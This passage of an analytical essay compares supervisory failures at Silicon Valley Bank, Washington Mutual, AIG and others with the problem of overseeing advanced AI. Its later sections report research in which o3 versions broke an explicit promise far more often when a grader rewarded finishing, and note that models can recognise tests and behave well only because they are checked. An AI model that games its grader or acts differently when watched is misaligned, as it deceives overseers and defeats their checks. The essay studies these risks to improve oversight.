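Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is a strict test of the reforms because its risks could be understood without a complex model such as a copula. The bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the American government or its agencies. Such bonds almost never default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A $100 bond that pays 1.5 percent a year for ten years is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank that holds the bond for the full ten years still gets its $100 back, but it may have to sell at a loss if depositors want their money sooner.

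About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, so depositors had good reason to withdraw quickly. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

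The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work within two months. The dates below come from that review.

| Date | What the supervisors knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Rated SVB's liquidity "strong" every year, and its overall condition satisfactory |
| 2020–2022 | Noted weaknesses in its handling of interest rate risk at three annual examinations, without issuing a formal finding |
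| Late 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered a lower rating for governance but decided the evidence was not yet strong enough |
| May 2022 | Found serious faults in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's management and overall ratings, and began work on an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest rate risk |
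| 1 December 2022 | Wrote to senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that selling bonds to pay them could cause large losses |
| March 2023 | Still had the enforcement agreement in draft when the bank failed |

The December memorandum described almost exactly how the bank would fail, three months before it did. The review also covers an earlier internal report, for the end of 2021, which noted that SVB had broken its own limit on how much it could lose from a change in interest rates. The bank dealt with such problems partly by changing its assumptions so that the measured risk fell. Its own accounts showed that by the end of 2022 the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their value on the balance sheet, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity of about $16 billion.

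The new tools were little help. SVB was not due to take a supervisory stress test until 2024, and even an earlier test would probably not have revealed the problem, because short-term interest rates stayed near zero in the severe scenario for 2022. A leverage ratio would not have revealed it either, since accounting rules let SVB value most of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them.

The Federal Reserve admits in the *Key Takeaways* from its review that supervisors "did not fully appreciate" SVB's weaknesses as it grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. The failure was therefore partly one of understanding, particularly of how fast such a concentrated group of depositors could leave. In the bank's last year, though, the main failure was that supervisors judged the problems correctly but did not act. They kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus,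 much as Beim had found at the New York Fed in 2009. Federal Reserve Board staff, who oversaw these supervisors, noticed nothing wrong. In 2022 they rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "strong" and credited the team supervising SVB with "superior ability".

### Three explanations for the delay

The 2023 review, overseen by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, put part of the blame on deregulation. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for all but the very largest banks, and the Board then raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets. That delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff also said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory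 staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, Newell (2023) told a House subcommittee that this diagnosis was wrong. Newell, a lawyer and senior fellow at a group that represents large banks, argued that the examiners had been "plenty assertive" about the wrong things, checking procedures when they should have looked at what could make the bank fail. He noted that a 2009 New York Fed report on the lessons of the financial crisis had urged supervisors to move away from studying banks' systems and towards assessing the risks themselves.

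The list of open findings largely supports him. SVB had 31 when it failed, while similar banks had around ten, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Of the 31, fifteen concerned technology, data security or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rate risk. The Office of Thrift Supervision had made the same mistake at AIG.

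A third account came in September 2026 from Starling, a consulting firm that the Federal Reserve had hired. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair, announced its first findings in a speech. According to Once, Starling concluded that staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than acting and being wrong, and nobody was sure who could make a decision. It rejected the idea that the 2018 law had caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" that would justify more deregulation.

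Each vice chair had a reason to prefer the account published under their name, because Barr wanted stricter rules and Bowman wants lighter ones. In 2023 Bowman objected that Barr's review "was the product of one board member" (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it is hard to accept Starling's verdict on the 2018 law over what staff said in interviews three years before. But the accounts are compatible on the main point. An examiner who fears being wrong will be even slower to act if managers have raised the standard of proof, and may turn to missing documents because those are easy to prove.

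### American supervision in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has since rebuilt its supervision to focus examiners on what could make a bank fail. In October 2025 it published operating principles that direct staff to find material financial risks and have banks deal with them early. In *Supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) told a House committee in June that a review of outstanding findings had turned up many about procedures or documentation. She drew the same lesson from SVB in another speech that summer, *Modernizing financial regulation*, saying that supervisors had failed to identify, understand and act on the risks that brought the bank down, and that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

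Several changes follow from this view:

- **Staff.** Bowman has cut the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division by about 30 percent, according to Once. The division sets policy and oversees the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the examiners, so the number of examiners has not necessarily fallen by as much.
- **Organisation.** The Federal Reserve is dividing supervision into five regions with one leader in charge of each, as Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports. It also plans to raise the sizes at which tougher standards begin.
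- **Ratings.** American regulators have proposed replacing subjective assessments of a bank's management with measurable factors.
- **Stress tests.** The Federal Reserve has proposed disclosing more about how it runs them.
- **Model risk.** Its revised guidance sets broad principles, adjusts them to a bank's size and complexity, and gives banks more freedom to adopt new technology.
- **Capital.** In March 2026 regulators proposed new capital rules for large and small banks, including lighter treatment of mortgages. They had already eased the leverage ratio for the largest banks. Small banks can now choose a simple leverage ratio of 8 percent in place of the risk-weighted rules.

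Supporters have good arguments for much of this. SVB shows that a long list of minor findings can distract both a bank and its examiners. Size thresholds that aren't adjusted for inflation gradually bring small, simple banks under rules meant for very large ones. Strict rules can also push lending to firms that supervisors know little about. Bowman testified that banks' share of new mortgages fell from about 60 percent in 2008 to 35 percent in 2023, although capital rules were only one possible cause.

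The new ratings are harder to defend given what happened at SVB. When supervisors finally lowered the bank's overall rating in August 2022, they still rated its capital, liquidity and exposure to market risk as satisfactory. The only component they rated lower was management, the most subjective of the six. A good numerical measure of interest rate risk would have shown the problem sooner, but someone would have had to choose it before rates rose. FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision* quotes Bowman as saying that the new focus "does not mean neglecting nonfinancial risk".

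Disclosing more about the stress tests could help outsiders find errors in the Federal Reserve's models and help banks plan their capital. InvestmentNews' *Fed supervisory shift toward transparency could steady markets and credit outlook* suggests that markets might also react less abruptly to the results. But a bank that knows the Federal Reserve's models in detail could favour assets whose risks the models understate, much as ABN Amro exploited its knowledge of S&P's test. The Federal Reserve could limit this by publishing its methods while changing the scenarios in ways banks can't predict.

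After Starling's findings, the Federal Reserve told examination teams to report every month, directly to the heads of supervision, any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. This may be the most useful change, though it was the least publicised. At SVB, it would have brought the doubts about interest rates to someone with authority as early as 2020. The reports will help only if those officials have the time and will to respond, and senior officials did receive the December 2022 memorandum.

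### Private credit

Since 2008 much lending to companies has moved from banks to private credit funds, which lend directly using money from pension funds, insurers and other investors. The International Monetary Fund estimated the market at about $2 trillion in 2023 and warned that large gaps in the data kept authorities from fully assessing its risks. The loans rarely trade, so they have no market price, and the funds' own managers largely decide what they are worth.

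Defenders point out that investors in most of these funds cannot demand their money back overnight, so a run like the one on SVB is less likely. But banks also lend to the funds. Bowman told Congress in June 2026 that bank lending to financial firms outside the banking system had grown rapidly, and that banks had tightened their terms because they worried about underwriting and the quality of collateral. A bank's supervisor can examine its loan to a fund. To predict how that loan would fare in a recession, the supervisor would also need to know what the fund had lent, to whom, and how much those borrowers owed elsewhere. An examiner at AIG in 2005 could have asked for the contracts, but a bank supervisor today generally has no right to demand a private fund's loan files and depends on whatever the fund has agreed to show the bank.

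## What the cases share, and whether ignorance was the main problem

Most of the overseers in earlier sections had better access to what they oversaw than a bank supervisor has to a private credit fund, but they made little use of it. The table compares ten cases, including the mortgage lender Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008.

| Case | Overseer and overseen | What the overseer missed | Whose model and figures | Main failure | Feasible check at the time |
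|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage CDOs | Rating agencies; CDO arrangers | How many BBB tranches would fail together | The agencies' own | Judging rightly but not acting | Assume that house prices fall |
| CPDOs | S&P; ABN Amro | How much spreads moved | The bank's | Given false information, later not acting | Calculate the volatility |
| AIG's swaps | OTS; AIG | Collateral calls | AIG's | Not looking | Read the contracts |
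| UBS | Directors and senior managers; CDO desk | Size of the thinly hedged holding | The desk's, and agency ratings | Not looking | Add up face values |
| Citigroup | Directors and senior managers; CDO business | How much AAA paper could lose | The bank's, and agency ratings | Not looking | Compare the holding with capital |
| Bear Stearns | SEC; Bear Stearns | A run by secured lenders | Bear's | Judging rightly but not acting | Limit debt and mortgages |
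| RBS | FSA; RBS | How much the bank could lose | The managers' assurances | Not looking | Test the assurances |
| London Whale | OCC; JPMorgan | Why VaR halved as the position grew | JPMorgan's | Not looking | Ask for the reason |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Federal Reserve; the bank | How fast depositors could leave | The bank's | Judging rightly but not acting | Compare bond losses with equity |
| Washington Mutual | OTS; the bank | Perhaps the eventual cost of weak loans | The examiners' own reviews | Judging rightly but not acting | The examiners made it |

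Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the rating agencies judged "rightly" only in the sense that their CDO model showed more risk than their ratings did, and even that model was too lenient.

In eight of the ten cases, the overseer relied on a model or figures from the party it was overseeing. This makes the overseer's assessment nearly worthless as a second opinion, because any mistake in the firm's model carries over into it, as happened at AIG.

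The rating agencies and the OTS examiners at Washington Mutual did form their own view, and they failed too. In both cases the overseer's income came from the firms it was judging. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that an independent view is not enough if the overseer could lose income by acting on it.

The cases differ most in complexity. Washington Mutual made home loans and Silicon Valley Bank bought government bonds, yet their supervisors did no better than the supervisors of firms that held many CDOs. Staffing also varied widely, from the SEC's few monitors to the OCC's large team at JPMorgan.

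"Looking but unable to judge" is not the main failure in any of the ten cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in five of them the overseers did not look, so they never found out whether they could have judged. The checks in the last column were also chosen with hindsight. Each is simple, but an examiner in 2005 would have had to pick it out from hundreds of possible questions.

### Washington Mutual

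If ignorance was the main problem, supervisors should have done well at Washington Mutual (WaMu), because its business was easy to understand. It took deposits and made mortgage loans, some through Long Beach, its subprime lender. It was the largest thrift the OTS supervised, with more than $300 billion of assets.

From 2004 to 2008 the OTS identified over 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu and Long Beach, including weak lending standards and poor risk management, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee's report. WaMu repeatedly promised to correct them and didn't. The OTS took no enforcement action to force the corrections until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

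The agency had enough people examining WaMu, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General found that it devoted significant resources to the work. Its examiners repeatedly raised concerns about the quality of the bank's assets, but the agency kept rating that quality satisfactory. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, WaMu's rating for overall safety and soundness also stayed satisfactory until the losses of 2008.

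The Senate subcommittee blamed the agency's culture, describing demoralised examiners, managers reluctant to use formal powers, and officials who treated banks as constituents. The OTS also resisted the FDIC's attempts to examine WaMu, which could have produced a second opinion. It had a financial reason to keep WaMu content, since thrifts' fees funded it and WaMu supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. When Senator Tom Coburn suggested at a hearing that the OTS had almost been an "enabler", the Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, agreed.

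Unwillingness may not explain everything. While house prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house or refinance, so bad loans caused few losses. An OTS manager could have accepted every finding about WaMu's lending and still honestly believed the lending would cost the bank little. But that belief is a poor excuse for letting the bank break the same promises for years, because the OTS could have enforced them without forecasting house prices.

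### Regulators who had the information

*Misdiagnosis* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2014) argues that the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FDIC also saw risks growing, had the power to respond and chose not to. It rejects the usual explanations, such as gaps between agencies, too few staff and too little authority. Barth had been chief economist of the OTS.

They draw on the FDIC's reviews of failed banks. In about 80 percent of the failures, inspectors had identified the fatal problem years earlier. In about 95 percent of the cases where the inspectors found material weaknesses, the agency did not take prompt and effective action, although a 1991 law required it to.

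The 80 percent figure covers only banks that failed, so it doesn't show how often examiners made the same criticism of banks that survived. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 banks fail and examiners had criticised 40 of them, but had also criticised 190 of the 950 that survived. Only 17 percent of the criticised banks would then have failed, and a manager who ignored a criticism would usually have seen the bank survive. That would make the inaction easier to understand, but it wouldn't justify it, because making a sound bank fix its lending standards costs far less than closing it.

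Barth and colleagues also point to a capital rule. From 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks treat a security protected by a credit default swap as being as safe as the swap's seller. Because AIG was rated AAA, a subprime CDO it insured also counted as AAA. The Federal Reserve could have withdrawn this treatment without valuing any CDOs. Barth and colleagues call its failure to do so "neither a failure of information nor a shortage of regulatory power".

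They are right about the power. Their own account is less clear about information, because it also describes Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, worrying in 2004 about how little anyone knew about these swaps. An official who knows information is missing and does not demand it is *not looking*, which is different from knowing the danger and ignoring it.

They attribute the inaction to a bias towards banks, like referees' bias towards the home team. They propose a separate agency that could see everything regulators see and whose only job would be to publish its assessment. Such an agency could have exposed the 500 findings at WaMu, but it would have had less to publish about AIG because AIG's supervisor had barely examined the swaps.

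### Analysts who understood but thought it unlikely

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, blame a mistaken belief about house prices. Their main evidence is an August 2005 report by Lehman Brothers analysts, which estimated losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios. The best three are combined here.

| House prices | Probability, according to Lehman | Loss on the pool |
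|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios of continued growth | 80% | 1–6% |
| No growth | 15% | 11.1% |
| A fall of 5 percent a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices fell further than in the "meltdown" scenario, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22 percent. The analysts had therefore understood quite well how losses depended on house prices. Their mistake was to think a fall so unlikely. Foote and colleagues found similar work at JPMorgan and UBS.

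The belief mattered more than the design of the loans. Only 12 percent of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 had a higher monthly payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan. Banning loans with rising payments would therefore have prevented few foreclosures. Payment increases first caught Michael Burry's attention, but his bet succeeded mainly because house prices fell.

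But optimism about house prices cannot justify the CDO ratings, even using Lehman's own probabilities. Pool losses of about 8 percent were enough to wipe out the average BBB tranche, and Lehman gave a 20 percent chance to scenarios with losses above 11 percent. A CDO made of BBB tranches would have lost nearly everything in those scenarios, while S&P's limit for a ten-year AAA rating was a 0.728 percent chance of default. Anyone who combined the loss threshold with Lehman's probabilities could have seen that the CDO was not AAA, even if they expected house prices to rise.

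Few people combined mortgage analysis with CDO analysis, because different teams did the work. Mortgage analysts modelled how individual borrowers would behave if house prices fell. CDO analysts estimated correlations from past market data, which included no national fall in house prices. Foote and colleagues place the breakdown "between different floors of the same Wall Street firm". At UBS, mortgage analysts published research showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank was buying CDOs built from them. In stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a former colleague recalls that one of these analysts, Tom Zimmerman, had been raising alarms about mortgage credit since 2005.

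Other research supports the view that outsiders could have done the mortgage half of the calculation. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) found that default models fitted to loans from 1998 to 2004 would have predicted large losses if given the later path of house prices. This support is only partly independent, because Gerardi and Willen worked on both papers. Löffler (2008) applied standard forecasting methods to data available in 2005 and got stress scenarios worse than the fall in house prices that followed. He wrote in December 2008, before prices had finished falling, and he knew which answer would look good. Even so, an overseer who ran such a model in 2005 would have had grounds to test a severe fall.

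Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to Foote and colleagues, objects that a widely shared mistake "does not absolve mortgage regulators from blame". The objection is fair, because a supervisor's job includes asking what happens if what most people believe is wrong.

### What securitisation managers did with their own money

If bankers had known that a crash was coming, they would have been deceiving their overseers, who would have needed stronger powers to investigate more than better models. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether bankers knew by looking at what they did with their own homes. It used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level securitisation managers, taken from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. It compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who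 did not practise property law.

If managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more. The figures show that they did the opposite in 2005, near the peak.

| Per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2 | 4 | 6 |

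The gap in purchases between managers and analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, although the gap between managers and lawyers could be. Managers' bonuses had grown, which might explain some of the buying. But Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the managers spent cautiously relative to their incomes, and the managers' property dealings did worse over the decade than those of the other two groups.

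This is good evidence against the idea that insiders generally foresaw the crash. It is weaker evidence on whether they knew they were selling bad loans, because a manager could think subprime mortgages were bad and still expect a house in Connecticut to gain value. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers had hedged in other ways. The study did not cover supervisors, whose beliefs nobody has tested in this way.

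### The commission, its dissenters and Kling

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split six to four. The majority, all appointed by Democrats, held that the crisis was avoidable and blamed both ignorance and a failure to use existing powers. It included Brooksley Born, whose review of derivatives other officials had blocked in 1998. The majority also wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". The Lehman and UBS research fits that description, but the home purchases suggest that many people in the business did not think the warnings applied to them.

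Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority had overemphasized weak regulation. They listed ten causes, among them a worldwide credit bubble and firms that had accumulated housing risk, some as a deliberate bet and others through inattention. That distinction fits the cases well, but it doesn't explain why supervisors tolerated both.

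The fourth, Peter Wallison, argued that there would have been no crisis without government policies to expand home ownership. If he was right, supervisors' understanding mattered little. Foote and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt his argument. The government had backed very risky mortgages since the 1940s, and by the late 1960s the average down payment on its loans to veterans was about 2 percent, yet these programmes had caused no comparable crisis.

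Kling (2009), in *Not What They Had in Mind*, disagrees most clearly with Barth and colleagues. Kling, a former economist at the Federal Reserve and Freddie Mac, argues that regulators "shared in the illusions" of the bankers. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he blames a "lack of knowledge among key policymakers" and denies that regulators lacked tools or will.

The capital rules support Kling. From 2002 American banks needed less capital for a highly rated tranche of someone else's subprime loans than for a safe mortgage they had made themselves. Officials would hardly have written such a rule if they had distrusted the ratings. But Kling also describes how specialists inside Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the banks saw more risk than the executives above them did, so at least part of what he calls a lack of knowledge was the executives' failure to listen to their own specialists.

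### How much each explanation covers

Unwillingness to act best explains WaMu, Bear Stearns and the last year of Silicon Valley Bank, because written records show that supervisors had already found serious problems. It also fits the third CPDO rating and much of what the rating agencies did with CDOs. It explains little about UBS and Citigroup, or about the OTS at AIG before 2007, where the people in charge had no such findings to act on.

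False beliefs explain much of that gap. Directors who were sure that AAA mortgage securities could not lose much saw no reason to ask how many the bank held, and the OTS saw no reason to read AIG's contracts. Other reassuring assumptions, such as the OCC's confidence in JPMorgan's risk management, had a similar effect in the London Whale and Silicon Valley Bank cases, which beliefs about house prices cannot explain.

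People often lacked basic facts, such as the size of a position or the terms of a contract, that they could have learned by asking. It is much harder to find something they could not have learned with effort. The best candidates are how closely mortgage defaults would cluster and which model could rate a CPDO, and in both cases the rating agencies also disregarded warnings they understood. Better training might have helped with those two questions, but it would have done little at WaMu, where the examiners already knew what was wrong with the loans.

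## How far the comparison with overseeing superhuman AI holds

WaMu's examiners could judge its loans, and many of the other overseers could probably have learned what they needed to know if they had tried. People who worry about AI systems more capable than their overseers fear a different failure, in which the overseer tries hard to judge and can't. Finance offers little direct evidence about that failure, so the comparison needs testing part by part. It has four premises:

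1. The overseer knows less than the party it oversees.
2. The overseer relies on that party for its information.
3. The overseen party shapes its work to pass the check.
4. Good results hide how little the overseer understands.

If all four hold, an overseer can keep approving dangerous work until something goes badly wrong.

Overseeing AI can mean overseeing an AI company or an AI system. Outside evaluators check the company, and the company's staff check the system, much as supervisors checked a bank and the bank's risk managers checked its traders. At UBS the risk managers missed the danger, so an outsider who learned everything they knew would have missed it too.

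### What evaluators know and who tells them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's tests. METR had hoped to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough. It judged that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress, relying partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

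They could still judge much of the work. They saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Outsiders can also reject a weak argument without knowing the right answer. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

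*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight an AI company's research needs and how much it gets. It distinguishes this gap from the ability to oversee, because a company that could oversee its research may still skip doing so to save money or through negligence. The Office of Thrift Supervision did much the same at AIG. AI oversight could therefore fail in the same way, even while people can still understand the systems.

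### Training a model to pass the check

AI companies train models partly on human ratings. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. This rewards whatever the raters approve of, including mistakes they find convincing.

A simple calculation shows why a weak rater is a problem. Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of one point. A rater scores each answer with some random error and picks the one with the highest score. The table assumes that quality and error are independent and normally distributed.

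| Standard deviation of the rater's errors | Score of the chosen answer, in points above average | True quality of the chosen answer, in points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

When the rater understands less, the chosen answer looks better but is actually worse. Training repeatedly selects answers this way. ABN Amro did something similar by hand when it searched for inputs that would earn its CPDO a AAA rating.

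Much training now uses automated graders instead of people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to please such a grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copy's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

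| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The effect also grew in a second model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

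The o3 versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend also varied from task to task. But the experiment is good evidence that training can produce a model that behaves well because it is being checked, which is the most worrying form of shaping work to pass a check.

### What a clean record proves

If a system behaves well in 300 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 such trials. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in the trials.

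A model that does whatever its grader rewards breaks that assumption. It passes every test in which the grader rewards good behaviour, so another thousand passes give no information about what it would do with a flawed grader or none. The subprime loan records of 2005 had a simpler problem. They came mostly from good years, and an examiner could correct for that by assuming a fall in house prices. The equivalent for AI is a test in which this model behaves differently from one that behaves well regardless of the grader. Højmark and colleagues built such a test, but they also found that models can sometimes recognise this kind of test.

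### Where the comparison breaks down

The financial overseers were as capable as the people they oversaw and mostly lacked facts and time. The New York Fed's analysts saw AIG's main danger within weeks, and JPMorgan's deputy chief risk officer worked out the London Whale's position about as quickly. If an AI system reasons better than any person, more facts and time may not be enough for people to oversee it.

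*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives reason to doubt that supervisors could easily have closed even the financial gap. It argues that it was "practically impossible to discover before" the crisis that it would come through subprime securities, because supervisors face an almost infinite number of signals and most alarms are false. The paper is probably right that nobody could reliably have predicted which product would cause the next crisis. But a supervisor did not need that prediction to calculate what AIG would owe if CDO prices fell.

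CDOs also had no aims, and they did not change when an examiner looked at them, though the bankers who built them could change what they showed the examiner. An AI system may be more like the banker in this respect. Even if AI systems don't have aims in the way people do, a test can mislead if their behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader.

Bankers were often fooled too. The securitisation managers who bought homes near the peak, for example, seem to have misjudged the housing market. The crisis is therefore a poor guide to overseeing a party that really does know better, and more useful for overseeing AI companies, which may also misjudge their own products in good faith.

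In finance, borrowers stopped paying, and the losses eventually revealed the mistake. Governments could then put new capital into the banks. A wrong answer from an AI system may never be discovered if nobody can check it, and a severe enough failure might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

Overseers of AI have one advantage over bank supervisors: they can test and inspect what they oversee more closely. Højmark's team ran two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about who was watching, which no supervisor could have done with a bank's CDO desk. Evaluators can also repeat a test thousands of times, read a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings.

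### Checking work without understanding it

People can check some AI work without understanding it. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but nobody has to follow the proof to be certain of the theorem.

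Software can be only partly checked by automated tests. They can check whether a program gives the right results in the cases that someone thought to include. But a precise test can still leave out something important, as S&P's test of the CPDO left out the size of the losses. There is no automatic check for questions such as whether a new AI model is safe to release.

The share of AI work that people can check in this way is unknown, and it would have to keep rising as AI does more. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's software each week and automatic checks settle 90 percent of them, leaving 100 for people to review. If the agents then make 10,000 changes a week, the automatic checks must settle 99 percent to keep the number for people to review at 100. Those remaining changes are likely to be the hardest to judge.

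*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes making checks mechanical wherever possible, so that people spend their effort on decisions, "which are rare", instead of changes, "which are many". This is sensible advice for saving time, but it leaves people with the work that most requires understanding.

### Sorting the financial remedies

Of the remedies that regulators tried after 2008, the first three in the table depend heavily on the overseer's understanding, and the last three depend on it much less.

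| Remedy in finance | Nearest equivalent for AI | What the overseer must understand | Effect of a widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring experts | Hiring AI researchers | The work itself | Stops helping once no person can follow the work |
| Reviewing a bank's models | Reviewing a company's safety tests | How a test could mislead | Weakens, especially if systems recognise tests |
| Resident examiners | Evaluators inside AI companies | What the company's staff know | Still reveals what the staff know, which may be too little |
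| Hard limits | Caps on what a system may do or use | How to measure what the cap covers | Holds if people can enforce it, but a permitted action may do more harm |
| Capital buffers | Backups and spare capacity | How large a loss could be | Covers only damage that people can repair |
| Refusing opaque products | Not relying on work that nobody can check | Whether a reliable check exists | Still works, but gives up more and more useful work |

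### Resident examiners for AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this access, along with equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

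Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Closing that gap would solve the problem supervisors had at AIG, which held contracts they had not read. It would not narrow the gap between Anthropic's own staff and its models.

A METR assessment that autumn shows what such access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

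In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version made this claim with less certainty. From one of the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Access to the private figures let METR correct a misleading impression, but finding this problem didn't require superhuman ability.

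The public could not check METR's reasoning in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping other AI developers, is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion much as investors trusted a rating when they couldn't see the loans.

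OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models.

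Two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of that promise.

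NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, who objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that few can talk to its employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restrictions matter because outsiders can learn from informal conversations which questions to ask, and the main problem at AIG was that the right question went unasked.

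### The case against the bank examiner comparison

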